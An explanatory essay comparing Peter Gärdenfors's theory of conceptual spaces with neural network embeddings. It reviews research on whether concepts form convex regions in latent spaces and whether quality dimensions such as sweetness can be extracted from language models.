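# Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces and the embeddings and latent spaces of neural networks

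## What a conceptual space is and how an embedding differs from it

The theory of conceptual spaces is an account of what concepts are and how people learn them. Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lund University in Sweden, set it out in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) and extended it to word meanings in *The Geometry of Meaning* (2014). He treats each thing a person perceives or thinks about as a point in a space. The axes of the space are qualities such as hue, weight or sweetness. Nearby points stand for similar things, and a concept is a region of the space.

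Artificial neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT and most other current AI, also turn words and images into points in a space, and they tend to place similar things close together. The list of numbers that a network assigns to a word, text or image is its embedding. Gärdenfors's theory requires a good deal more of a conceptual space than that similar things lie close together, so a space of embeddings does not count as one on that basis alone.

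### Three levels of representation

Gärdenfors trained in logic and learned to program with symbols, but he turned to geometry because of a puzzle about induction. In an interview, BJKS Podcast's *69. Peter Gärdenfors*, he illustrates the puzzle with "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green before some date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date was grue as well as green, yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. In logic, both words are simply predicates, and there is no reason to generalise from one and not the other. Gärdenfors wanted a criterion for which concepts are natural enough to generalise from, and he found it in the shape of the region a concept occupies.

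Neural networks offered another alternative to logic, since they learn patterns from examples and need no definitions. In the same interview he names two drawbacks: people do not know exactly what a network has learned, and it needs far more examples than a child does. Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, had already described the first drawback more generally, writing that networks to a large extent "lack a higher-level theory of representation". For example, a reader with a complete list of a network's connection strengths could not tell from it which ones relate to colour.

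He therefore distinguishes three levels. At the symbolic level, thinking is manipulating symbols by rules, as in a logical proof or a conventional computer program. At the associationist level, links between many small elements carry the information, and neural networks are the main modern example. The conceptual level lies between them and represents information geometrically. Gärdenfors treats the three as descriptions of the same cognition at different resolutions, not as rivals, and he finds symbols too coarse and connections too fine for many purposes.

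On this view, a network could contain a conceptual space. Gärdenfors says in the BJKS Podcast interview that one can train networks to produce the regions his theory describes, so he objects more to how people describe networks than to what networks can do. A forum post, *My current thinking about ChatGPT*, goes further, openly speculating that the space in which ChatGPT represents text may be Gärdenfors's middle level. The post quotes a passage from *Conceptual Spaces* that lists vector calculations and coordinate transformations as the typical operations of that level. By that test alone, nearly every network would qualify, because networks mostly multiply vectors by matrices. It is harder to determine whether the vectors have the structure that makes a space conceptual.

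### Dimensions, domains and regions

A quality dimension is a property by which people can compare things, such as pitch, temperature or weight. Each dimension has its own geometry. Weight is a line that starts at zero, while hue is a circle. A few dimensions, such as kinship, have only separate positions, a countable number of steps apart.

Gärdenfors calls dimensions integral when something cannot be given a value on one without a value on the others, as with the pitch and loudness of a tone. Weight and hue are separable, since one can state a parcel's weight without stating its colour. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all others. His standard example is colour, whose dimensions are hue, saturation (from grey to vivid) and brightness. These describe colour as people experience it, which differs from the physics of light. Hues form a circle, while wavelengths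 lie along a line. Colour dimensions also differ between species. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, mention that some birds have a four-dimensional colour space and can tell a pure green from a mixture of blue and yellow, which most humans cannot.

A conceptual space consists of one or more domains together with a distance function. In the commonest version the distance between two points *x* and *y* is

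*d*(*x*, *y*) = √( *w*₁(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + *w*ₙ(*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)² )

which is the ordinary Euclidean distance with a weight *w* on each dimension. The weights express salience, meaning how much attention a dimension gets, and they change with the situation. To a musician, Gärdenfors remarks in the interview, a piano is more like a flute than like an armchair. To someone moving house it is more like the armchair.

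Gärdenfors (2024), in *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, separates properties from concepts. A property, such as red, is a region of one domain. His central thesis, Criterion P, is that a natural property is a convex region of a single domain. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points, so if two shades are both red, every shade between them is red too. The thesis implies that no language should have a single colour word for "green or orange", because those two regions of the colour domain do not touch. He proposes convexity as a necessary condition for a property to be natural and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

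A concept such as apple combines regions from several domains, including size, shape, colour, taste and weight. It also includes the correlations among them, since colour and taste change together as the fruit ripens, and how salient each domain is. "Roe" and "caviar" both denote fish eggs, but for Gärdenfors "roe" emphasises the biology and "caviar" the food.

Gärdenfors thinks some dimensions of a conceptual space are inborn or nearly so, especially the sensory ones, but children learn others. In Jean Piaget's experiments, small children confused the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and did not represent the two separately until about age five. Scientists have added still more dimensions, as when Newton distinguished mass from weight. Learning dimensions from data therefore does not disqualify a network's space from being a conceptual space.

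### How prototypes divide a space

Convexity fits well with an older finding in psychology. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed in the 1970s that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. We would expect such differences if a concept is a convex region, because some points lie near its centre and others near its edge. The most typical point is called the prototype.

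Convex regions can also be derived from prototypes. Assigning every point in the space to its nearest prototype produces a Voronoi tessellation, a division of the space into cells with one prototype in each. With Euclidean distance, the cells are always convex. The points equally far from two prototypes form a straight line (in three dimensions, a plane), and everything on one side of it is nearer to one of the two. Each cell is what remains after such straight cuts between its prototype and all the others, and straight cuts cannot produce a dent.

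A conceptual space for fruit might have two dimensions, sweetness and sourness, each running from 0 to 10. Three known fruits of kind A are at (1, 7), (2, 9) and (3, 8). Gärdenfors suggests taking the mean of the known examples as the prototype, which here gives (2, 8). If the prototype of kind B is (8, 5), a new fruit at (4, 5) is classified as an A, because its squared distance to A's prototype is (4 − 2)² + (5 − 8)² = 13 and its squared distance to B's is (4 − 8)² + (5 − 5)² = 16.

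If the weight of sourness rises to 3, the squared distance to A becomes 4 + 3 × 9 = 31, while the squared distance to B stays at 16 because the new fruit is exactly as sour as B. The fruit is now a B because the border between the two cells has rotated, although neither the fruit nor the prototypes have changed. Any sourness weight above 4/3 would also make it a B.

The example also shows why Gärdenfors thinks geometry explains fast learning. Three tastings fixed a prototype for A, and the prototypes for A and B together classified every possible combination of sweetness and sourness, including those nobody had tasted. Most of the information needed for this came from the space, which the learner already had. A learner without the right dimensions, or with the wrong weights, would learn much less from the same three fruits.

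### How an embedding arises

Word embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the contexts in which an expression appears give information about its meaning (*What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, 2020). Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, gives the example of "cat" and "dog", which both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet". In early models, each coordinate of a word's vector recorded how often the word occurred near one particular other word. In the 2010s researchers turned to neural networks that learn word vectors by making predictions.

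Training starts from random numbers. The network uses a word's vector to predict which words appear near it, and compares the prediction with real text. A correction procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction, and this repeats across a very large collection of text. "Cat" and "dog" have to support many of the same predictions, so their vectors move close together. A network that classifies images is trained in a similar way, but it predicts labels instead of neighbouring words, and its vectors end up where the last step of the computation can tell the labels apart.

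No one specifies which qualities the network should use, and in the simplest word models nothing ties a quality to a particular axis. These models' predictions depend only on dot products, which are computed by multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the predictions stay the same even though each coordinate is now a different mixture of the old ones.

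These early embeddings give each word one fixed vector. Boleda points out that "mouse" therefore has the same vector in a sentence about an animal and in one about a computer. A large language model also starts with a table of fixed vectors, which she likens to its lexicon, but then passes them through many layers. Each layer recomputes each word's vector using other words in the text (only the preceding words in GPT-type models), so "mouse" ends up with different vectors in "the cat chased a mouse" and "the computer came with a mouse". Each layer has its own latent space, so anyone making a claim about "the" space of a language model has to specify the layer.

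Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals the cosine of the angle between them, so whatever their lengths, it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The new fruit has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with A and 0.94 with B, so it is classified as a B even with equal weights. A faintly sweet and faintly sour fruit at (1, 1) would also count as identical to an intense one at (9, 9). Ignoring length may do no harm with word vectors, but on quality dimensions it discards important information, because the distance from zero is the strength of a taste or the heaviness of a stone.

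### The two side by side

| | Conceptual space | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Perception, later learning, culture and science | Training to predict words or labels |
| Number of dimensions | Few in each domain (three for colour) | Dozens to thousands |
| Meaning of the axes | Each is a quality, such as hue | None assigned in advance |
| Domains | Built in: integral dimensions, separable from the rest | No division given; any grouping has to emerge in training |
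| Distance | A metric, often Euclidean, with weights that follow attention | Usually cosine similarity, with no salience weights |
| What counts as a concept | A region, convex if the concept is natural | Unsettled: a word is a point, but researchers also treat concepts as directions or as decision regions |

In *Probing the Conceptual Space of ChatGPT and GPT-4*, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2023) explore whether large language models can help to build a conceptual space, in which one can compare concepts along particular dimensions such as size, colour or shape. They also note that such a space is difficult to learn from text because writers rarely mention some of the features it needs, including shape. Yet Gärdenfors says in the BJKS Podcast interview that children rely mostly on shape when they learn words for new kinds of object.

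Embeddings cover more concepts than conceptual spaces do. Gärdenfors said the main obstacle to applying his theory was that researchers had worked out hardly any of the relevant dimensions outside perception. In the interview, he says he leaves out verbs such as "speculate" because he has no idea what the underlying space is. A language model has vectors for both "speculate" and "red".

Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, propose conceptual spaces as a common language between symbolic programs and neural networks. A footnote gives an early comparison with word embeddings. They acknowledge that both approaches represent meanings as points in a space, but raise two objections. Word embeddings were built to model how similar words are, not to represent conceptual information in a form that supports reasoning from prototypes. They also call the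 dimensions of word embeddings "essentially meaningless", whereas quality dimensions reflect salient features of the thing represented. They conclude that embeddings are an intermediate step between raw data and the conceptual level.

They support the second objection by saying that the dimensions correspond to the words that co-occur most significantly with a given word. That describes the older count vectors better than the trained embeddings they cite. A coordinate that counts occurrences near "vet" at least has a name, even if it is not a quality. A coordinate in a trained embedding usually has no name, so their conclusion on this point is, if anything, too mild. But that conclusion concerns only the axes. A space with meaningless axes can still contain a direction that runs from small things to large ones, at an angle to every axis.

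Balkenius and Gärdenfors describe something similar in the brain. Young and Yamane recorded the responses of many neurons in macaque monkeys as the monkeys looked at faces. No single neuron's activity revealed the dimensions of the faces, but when the researchers reduced the whole pattern of activity to a space of few dimensions, two of them accounted for most of the variation, and similar faces lay close together. Balkenius and Gärdenfors treat the neural code and the psychological space as two levels of representation, linked by a reduction that preserves similarity. Two dimensions were enough partly because of the faces used in the experiment, and the account is about brains, not artificial networks. If the analogy with artificial networks holds, though, the raw embedding belongs to the associationist level, and any conceptual space would be a simpler structure inside it.

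Gärdenfors's remarks on deep learning are mainly about learning speed. In the BJKS Podcast interview, he expects that deep learning systems would learn much faster if they represented concepts by dimensions. Gärdenfors (2024) contrasts the billions of examples used to train ChatGPT with the single example that is often enough for a child, but neither remark evaluates embeddings.

The theory does supply the terms for one. It sets four requirements, and a network might meet some of them and fail others:

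- Its concepts should occupy convex regions, so that whatever lies between two apples is also an apple.
- Its space should have dimensions that stand for qualities and sort into domains, whether these coincide with the axes or appear only after someone extracts them.
- Its distances should match human judgements of similarity, at least if the space is to serve as a model of human concepts. Gärdenfors lets a robot work with physical magnitudes such as brightness or the pressure of its grip.
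- It should have grounding, a connection through perception, action or some other route to the things it represents. The lack of it, Boleda reports, is a major philosophical objection to models that learn from text alone.

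## Whether concepts form convex regions in latent spaces

Gärdenfors wants concepts to be convex partly because convexity would help explain how people learn words so quickly. He calculates that a teenager who knows 50,000 to 60,000 words at the end of high school has learned nine or ten a day throughout childhood. Often a single example of a word is enough. A child who assumes that words cover convex regions can infer from two examples of red that every shade between them is also red. A single example can serve as a prototype, and the prototypes of words the child already knows then determine the borders of the new word's region.

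Balkenius and Gärdenfors add that convexity is crucial for effective communication. Two people rarely learn a word from the same examples, so their regions for it will differ somewhat. But the overlap of two convex regions is also convex, so if both people call two shades red, they will also both call every shade in between red.

### Two ways to measure convexity

The main test on neural networks is in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023), from the Technical University of Denmark. The paper introduces two measures of how convex a model's decision regions are and applies them to five networks. A decision region is the set of points that a model assigns to one class. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in July 2025.

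Euclidean convexity follows the standard definition. The researchers take two items that the network puts in the same class, such as two photographs of goldfish, and record their vectors at some layer. They mark ten equally spaced points on the straight line between the vectors and feed each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that the network assigns to that class, averaged over many pairs.

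Straight lines may be the wrong test, however, if the vectors of real photographs lie only on a curved surface within the latent space. The point halfway between two goldfish vectors may then be one that no photograph would produce, just as the midpoint of a straight line from London to Sydney is deep underground.

Graph convexity therefore uses only real items. The researchers link each item to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest route along these links from one goldfish to another. The score is the share of stops between them that are also goldfish, so a route with four goldfish among its five stops scores 0.8. Direct neighbours score 1, and a pair with no route scores 0.

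The two measures can disagree. A crescent-shaped class can pass the graph test but fail the Euclidean one, because a straight line between its tips leaves the crescent. A class whose items form two separate clumps can pass the Euclidean test but fail the graph test if the shortest route between the clumps in the graph runs through another class. Across the classes in the study, the two scores had a correlation of 0.57.

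### What the tests found

All five networks had first learned from unlabelled data, typically by filling in hidden parts of the input. Tětková and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's last layer, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and used the classifier's predictions to define the decision regions. They then compared these pretrained networks with fine-tuned versions, whose internal layers had also learned from labelled examples.

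| Data | Network | Classes | Graph convexity with random labels | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 kinds of object | 0.13% | 46.8%, 83.6% |
| Wrist movements | ResNet | 4 levels of activity | 25.05% | 72.2%, 77.0% |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 digits | 9.15% | 64%, 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 topics | 5.13% | 60%, 68.9% |
| Microscope images | I-JEPA | 8 types of blood cell | 12.74% | 85.3%, 93.5% |

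The random-label column gives a baseline. With random labels and *C* classes of equal size, each stop on a route has about a 1/*C* chance of belonging to the right class. Scores with the real labels were well above this for all five kinds of data, and fine-tuning generally raised them. In the last layer of the blood-cell network, for example, graph convexity rose from 78.4% to 98.9%.

However, a network can beat this baseline just by placing items of the same class near each other, which is much less than convexity requires. A high average score also doesn't show that the classes are convex. Euclidean convexity in the first layer of the pretrained wrist-movement network, for example, was about 80%. A network would get that score if the line between every pair of items left the class at two of its ten points, even though none of those lines would satisfy the definition of convexity. Tětková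 and colleagues therefore describe the convexity they found as approximate.

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* also tested whether convexity helps learning, by comparing each class's convexity before fine-tuning with the network's accuracy on that class afterwards. In the 2023 preprint, the correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so convexity accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy (the correlation squared). The supplement to the journal version gives a correlation of 0.265 for graph convexity over the 1,000 photograph classes, or 7% of the variation. Three estimates of intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of parameters that can describe a class, had correlations below 0.09.

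With all five kinds of data pooled, graph convexity in the last layer accounted for 27% of the variation. For individual kinds of data, it ranged from under 1% for speech to 69% for wrist movements, though the wrist movement figure is based on only four classes. The pooled figure may partly reflect differences between the datasets, since graph convexity scores tend to be higher when there are fewer classes.

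Jensen (2025) writes in the university's announcement, *Peeking inside AI brains machines learn like us*, that models with more convex regions learn a specialist task better. This is only a weak tendency, with many exceptions. Gärdenfors wants convexity to explain learning from a few examples, but the networks in this experiment trained on many. The speech network learned ten digits from about 24,000 recordings, and the text network learned twenty topics from 10,000 posts.

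### Convexity by construction

Euclidean convexity in the last layer is no evidence for Gärdenfors's theory, because the classifier guarantees it. The classifier gives each class a score by multiplying the vector's coordinates by fixed weights and adding the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Suppose goldfish has the highest score at two points. Halfway between them, each class's score is the average of its scores at the two ends, so goldfish must still have the highest score. The same reasoning applies to every other point on the line between them.

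Tětková and colleagues prove this. Their proof does not cover earlier layers, because later layers can bend the space, and a deep network can in principle produce a region of any shape, even one in several pieces. It also does not cover graph convexity, which in some networks was well below 100% even in the last layer. The evidence therefore has to come from earlier layers and from the graph measure. For the graph measure, the random baselines at least rule out the possibility that any labelling would produce the same score.

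Spaces with many dimensions also make classes easy to separate. In a plane, a straight line can divide three points in any way, unless all three lie on one line. More generally, a flat boundary in *D* dimensions can produce any split of up to *D* + 1 points, provided no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. Four of the five networks have 768-dimensional vectors, so a flat boundary could correctly split 769 such points even if their labels were random. A linear probe that perfectly separates a few hundred training examples therefore shows little until it also works on new ones. The Euclidean measure is less vulnerable because it tests new points between the examples.

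A more serious limitation is that the regions are defined by the labels the model predicts. Before fine-tuning, the photograph classifier gave the correct label less than half the time, so its goldfish region could be convex and still contain many images of other things. *Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models* (2024) uses the graph measure with the true labels instead.

### Convexity and human judgements

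Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, also used categories that came from people. They measured the graph convexity of 27 broad object categories in three families of image network (ViT, BEiT and data2vec), testing two sizes of each before and after fine-tuning. In the last layers of the pretrained networks, scores ranged from 20% to 59%, compared with about 4% expected for random labels. The networks therefore group objects somewhat as people do, but many of the paths between objects in the same category pass through objects in other categories.

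The researchers then compared convexity with human judgements of similarity. In an earlier experiment, people had picked the odd one out of three pictures. For a network, the odd one out is the picture left over after pairing the two whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time, and people match each other 67% of the time. The last layers of the pretrained networks matched the human choice 35% to 42% of the time, and the middle layers matched it more often.

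In the first half of the layers, networks with more convex categories also agreed more with people. In later layers, the correlation was mostly positive for pretrained networks but strongly negative for fine-tuned ones. These correlations are uncertain because they are based on only six networks of each kind.

Dorszewski and colleagues also increased the agreement deliberately. They used human choices to fit an affine transformation and applied it to the networks' vectors. Such a transformation can stretch, rotate, skew and shift a space but cannot bend it. In the last layers of the pretrained networks, agreement rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points and graph convexity by an average of 3.1, although convexity fell in one of the six networks. In the fine-tuned networks, agreement rose by 13.0 points while convexity fell slightly in most cases.

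Raising convexity did not reliably raise agreement with human similarity judgments either. Fine-tuning increased convexity by 27 points on average but agreement by less than one. In the larger BEiT network, convexity rose from 20% to 72% while agreement fell slightly. In both data2vec networks, agreement fell by 6 to 7 points even though convexity rose.

### Why convexity leaves the distances open

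Concepts can form convex regions in a latent space even when distances in that space don't reflect similarity. An invertible affine transformation maps straight lines to straight lines, so it keeps every convex region convex, but it can change which points are closest to each other.

In the fruit example, stretching the sourness axis by √3 changes distances in the same way as giving sourness a weight of 3. The old regions for A and B stretch with the space and remain convex. The new fruit is still in A's region, but its nearest prototype is now B's. Someone who knew only that the regions were convex could not tell which version of the space was right, or rule out a version whose axes mixed sweetness with sourness. Euclidean convexity therefore cannot show that a latent space has the right axes or distances.

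Graph convexity depends more on distance. Tětková and colleagues prove that rotating, shifting, reflecting or uniformly scaling the space does not change it, but stretching the space unequally can. Because rotation leaves it unchanged, graph convexity cannot identify the right axes either. The distances it uses are also the network's, which may differ from a person's.

Tětková and colleagues regard this stability as an advantage. Two networks can behave identically even if one's vectors are an affine transformation of the other's, because the next layer can compensate. A measure of what a network has learned should arguably ignore such differences. But the differences matter for similarity, which Gärdenfors represents by distance.

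### Concepts that no flat boundary separates

A network can make its classes linearly separable without doing the same for a concept that several classes share. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer might put the four animals at the corners of a square, with the striped ones, tigers and zebras, diagonally opposite each other. Straight lines can then separate the four classes, but no single line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

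Crabbé and van der Schaar compared how accurately linear classifiers and classifiers that allow curved boundaries detect concepts in real networks. The networks were trained on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, and the concepts included a loop in a digit and the colour of a wing. Each classifier learned from 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, and was then tested on new examples. The classifiers that allow curved boundaries were substantially more accurate, especially in deeper layers, which have fewer dimensions and so make flat boundaries harder to find.

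They also used each method to score how strongly a class is associated with a concept. For birds, they compared these scores with the share of birds in each species that people had marked as having the feature. The correlation was 0.86 for the curved regions and 0.52 for the linear method. A linear probe can thus miss a concept that the network has learned.

These results count more strongly against linear separability than against convexity. A flat boundary can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap, so if none separates a concept from its absence, the two cannot both be convex. But Gärdenfors requires only the concept to be convex. Red, for example, is convex even though other colours surround it on several sides. Criterion P also limits this requirement to the property's own domain. Tigers and zebras would lie close together in a domain of surface patterns, but a latent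 space for recognising animals also has to represent everything that distinguishes them.

### Large language models

RoBERTa, the text network in the Danish study, dates from 2019 and fills gaps in text, whereas models like ChatGPT write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The output layer of these newer models also guarantees some convexity. It gives every possible next token a linear score, so the points at which a given token scores highest form a convex cell. Ma and Wolfinger (2026) show in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* that these cells form a weighted Voronoi tessellation, in which each token's weight enlarges or shrinks its cell.

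Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells and a category as a union of them, so "pet" combines the cells for "dog", "cat" and other animals. Each cell is convex, but a union of convex regions need not be, so a category may not be convex. The cell for "dog" contains the points at which the model is about to write "dog", which are not quite the same as the points at which it represents a dog.

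*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a stronger claim, that a language model represents a category as a convex polytope (a solid with flat sides) whose corners are the vectors of the category's members. But any finite set of points spans such a solid, whether or not the points have anything in common. Ma and Wolfinger cite Golechha and colleagues (2025), who found the same structures for random, meaningless sets of concepts.

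Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) come closer to the Euclidean test in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". They then shifted the vector after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's vector to the other's and measured how the model's final output changed. For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as two that differed only in "mist" and "dust", it changed gradually. Untrained models showed no jumps, and the jumps became sharper with training and in larger models.

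Convex regions would produce a single jump, since a straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again. But Janiak and colleagues did not calculate a convexity score, and their regions group prompts by what the model will write next, which can be the same word for prompts about quite different things.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) looked for regions that correspond to topics. They divided the latent spaces of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, into as many as 32,000 overlapping clusters. Some clusters were narrow, such as one for uses of the word "National", and others covered broad themes such as films. Complex concepts, such as emotions, typically spanned several neighbouring clusters. Each cluster is roughly an ellipsoid, which is convex, but a group of ellipsoids can have gaps and dents. Emotions would form a convex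 region only if the points between their clusters also represented emotions.

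## Whether latent spaces have meaningful dimensions and domains

The individual coordinates of an embedding rarely have meaning on their own, so a search for quality dimensions has to include directions that are not aligned with the axes.

Suppose a network stored each fruit from the earlier example as two coordinates, sweetness plus sourness and sweetness minus sourness. Fruit A's prototype, with sweetness 2 and sourness 8, would become (10, −6). B's would become (13, 3), and the faint fruit at (1, 1) would become (2, 0). Neither coordinate measures sweetness, and the second is higher for the faint fruit than for A, although the faint fruit is less sweet. But adding the coordinates and halving the result gives each fruit's exact sweetness, which is 2 for A, 8 for B and 1 for the faint fruit.

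### Finding a direction

That calculation is the dot product of each fruit's vector with *w* = (½, ½). In a real network nobody knows *w* in advance, so researchers estimate it from human ratings. They choose *w* and a constant *b* so that

*w* · *x* + *b*

comes as close as possible to the sweetness rating of each food, where *x* is the food's vector. They can then rank other foods by *w* · *x*. This is a linear probe, so a close fit means little until it also holds for foods that played no part in the fitting. Even then, the direction may have picked up some other property that happens to accompany sweetness in the sample.

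Researchers at Cardiff University have spent several years trying to extract such dimensions from language models. In *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?*, Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert (2023) first tested whether the models had the necessary knowledge. They used ratings of 590 foods for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, umami and fattiness, from twelve assessors who had trained for 55 hours. To rank the foods by sweetness with GPT-3, they calculated the probability the model gave to the word "sweet" after "[food] tastes".

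The largest GPT-3 model's rankings correlated with the assessors' at 0.55 for sweetness, 0.63 for saltiness and 0.27 for bitterness. Its mistakes included ranking a cracker with Nutella 324th for sweetness, when the assessors' ratings put it fifth, and cooked bell pepper 8th instead of 252nd. DeBERTa, a model hundreds of times smaller, did better on four of the six qualities, with a correlation of 0.69 for sweetness. The researchers had fine-tuned it on about 51,000 examples of properties that things do or do not have.

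They also tested size and height, using questions such as whether an ant is larger than a bird. On size, GPT-3 answered 80% correctly, DeBERTa 94% and GPT-4 99%, although the researchers had to repair GPT-4's lists by hand. On mass, DeBERTa answered only 43% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

A ranking based on a model's answers does not show where sweetness is represented in its latent space, or whether it corresponds to a direction there. A later Cardiff study used the vectors themselves.

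### Using an extreme case as a dimension

Ratings are scarce for most qualities, so researchers often estimate a direction from a few examples at each extreme. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) warn in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* that if banana is the only example of a sweet food, the direction may represent yellowness. They instead embed a description of an extreme case, such as "a very sweet food", and estimate a banana's sweetness as the dot product of that vector and the vector for "food item banana".

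This barely worked at first, because the descriptions and the foods occupied different parts of the latent space. Kumar and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to bring them together. They had GPT-4o produce 123 descriptions, such as "long river", each with seven examples (the Nile, the Amazon and so on) and four descriptions that did not fit, such as "short river" and "small city". Training reduced the quantity

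−log [ exp(*f*₀ · *c* / *T*) / ∑ₖ exp(*fₖ* · *c* / *T*) ]

where *c* is the mean vector of the seven rivers, *f*₀ is the vector for "long river", *f*₁ to *f*₄ are the vectors for the wrong descriptions, and the sum runs over all five. *T* is a constant that controls how sharply the formula distinguishes between them. The quantity falls as *c* aligns with the right description and away from the wrong ones.

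A second training goal was to put pairs of items in the right order, using human ratings from other domains. For the taste test, these were ratings of 30 types of rock, 200 smells and 364 pieces of music. The baseline was a version of the same model fine-tuned to compare two items directly. The table gives the percentage of pairs of foods that Llama3-8B put in the right order. Guessing would score 50%.

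| Quality | Dot product, before fine-tuning | Dot product, after fine-tuning | Direct comparison, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 55.6 | 78.2 | 79.7 |
| Saltiness | 57.6 | 79.1 | 71.5 |
| Sourness | 50.6 | 70.0 | 62.7 |
| Bitterness | 47.1 | 60.6 | 62.1 |
| Umami | 62.1 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Fattiness | 48.2 | 75.0 | 72.1 |
| Average | 53.5 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

The dot products also indicate how sweet a food is, not just where it ranks, and their correlation with the assessors' sweetness ratings was 0.75. Outside taste, the scores tracked the lightness of rocks and the pleasantness of smells fairly well, but most other qualities of rocks and smells only weakly.

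Many of the errors came from single words. The model scored coffee with sugar far too high on sweetness, broccoli with cream too high on fattiness, and a track by the group Soul Position too high on "transcendence", presumably because of the word "soul". In a separate test on recipes, it handled negative requirements such as "lactose-free" poorly. A taste dimension should reflect how the whole dish tastes, but these scores partly measure whether its name contains a word associated with the quality.

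### Whether fine-tuning finds a dimension or creates one

The rise from 53.5% to 72.6% has two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have only aligned the descriptions with dimensions the model already had, or it may have created the dimensions that the researchers then measured.

The case for extraction is strong as far as knowledge goes, because most of the information these models have about taste evidently came from pretraining. The 123 descriptions included none of the taste qualities under test, and ratings of rocks and music could hardly have taught the model how sour a redcurrant is. Accuracy also peaked at around 100 to 150 descriptions, so adding more did not help. DeBERTa's fine-tuning examples likewise contained nothing about sweetness, yet sweetness was its best taste dimension. When Chatterjee and colleagues removed the examples about bitterness, its correlation for bitterness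 did not change. Removing those about sourness lowered that correlation from 0.44 to 0.35.

If the foods and the descriptions already had matching layouts in the pretrained space, a rotation should have been enough to line them up. Kumar and colleagues tried a rotation with 5,670 descriptions, leaving the model unchanged, and accuracy on taste reached only 54.6%. Fine-tuning must therefore have done more than rotate one set of vectors towards the other.

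The original space might still have a sweetness direction that "a very sweet food" doesn't point along. A more direct check would be to fit *w* to the ratings of some foods in the unchanged model and test it on the rest. Researchers have found many such directions in other pretrained embeddings, as Kumar and colleagues note, though directions for perceptual qualities proved harder to find than most.

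A model can also contain information that no single direction recovers. After fine-tuning, Mistral-24B identified the taller of two objects 92% of the time by comparing them directly, but only 66% of the time through dot products. Correct answers therefore don't show that a model has a corresponding dimension, and it may have the information even when a direction scores poorly.

Even a reliable set of directions would not amount to a domain, because the method could not have shown which qualities belong together, such as sweetness with sourness rather than with height. Psychologists had already established the six taste qualities, and the researchers decided to treat them as a group.

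### Choosing or building the dimensions

In *From Distributional Semantics to Conceptual Spaces* (2015), Stephen McGregor and colleagues used the older kind of word vector, which has one coordinate for each co-occurring word, and selected coordinates to suit the context. Given "apple" and "pear", a method like this keeps the coordinates on which both score highly, which might include "juice" and "orchard", while "apple" and "laptop" would lead it to keep others. This is similar to setting each of Gärdenfors's salience weights to either one or zero. The dimensions have names and come directly from the statistics of the text, so fine-tuning could not have imposed them. But "orchard" is not a quality that an apple has more or less of, and a selection of such words represents a context rather than a domain.

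The opposite approach is to choose the domains first and build them into the network. In *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions*, Clark, Lerchner and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind had assumed that networks would learn separable dimensions or subspaces from raw data. Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, specified these dimensions by hand. In a VAE, or variational autoencoder, an encoder turns an image into a bell curve on each of a few dimensions, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the image from a point drawn from those curves. The Conceptual VAE had one dimension each for colour, size, shape and vertical position, plus two spare ones.

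Each word also had its own bell curve on the dimension for its domain. For an image with the labels "blue", "small", "square" and "bottom", training pulled the image's colour coordinate towards the curve for "blue", its size coordinate towards the curve for "small", and so on. Training also moved the curves. After 3,000 images, blue was centred at −0.77, green at −0.08 and red at 0.83, and the model named each attribute of new images correctly at least 97% of the time. The concepts are graded versions of Gärdenfors's convex regions, because the points where a bell curve exceeds any given height form a single interval.

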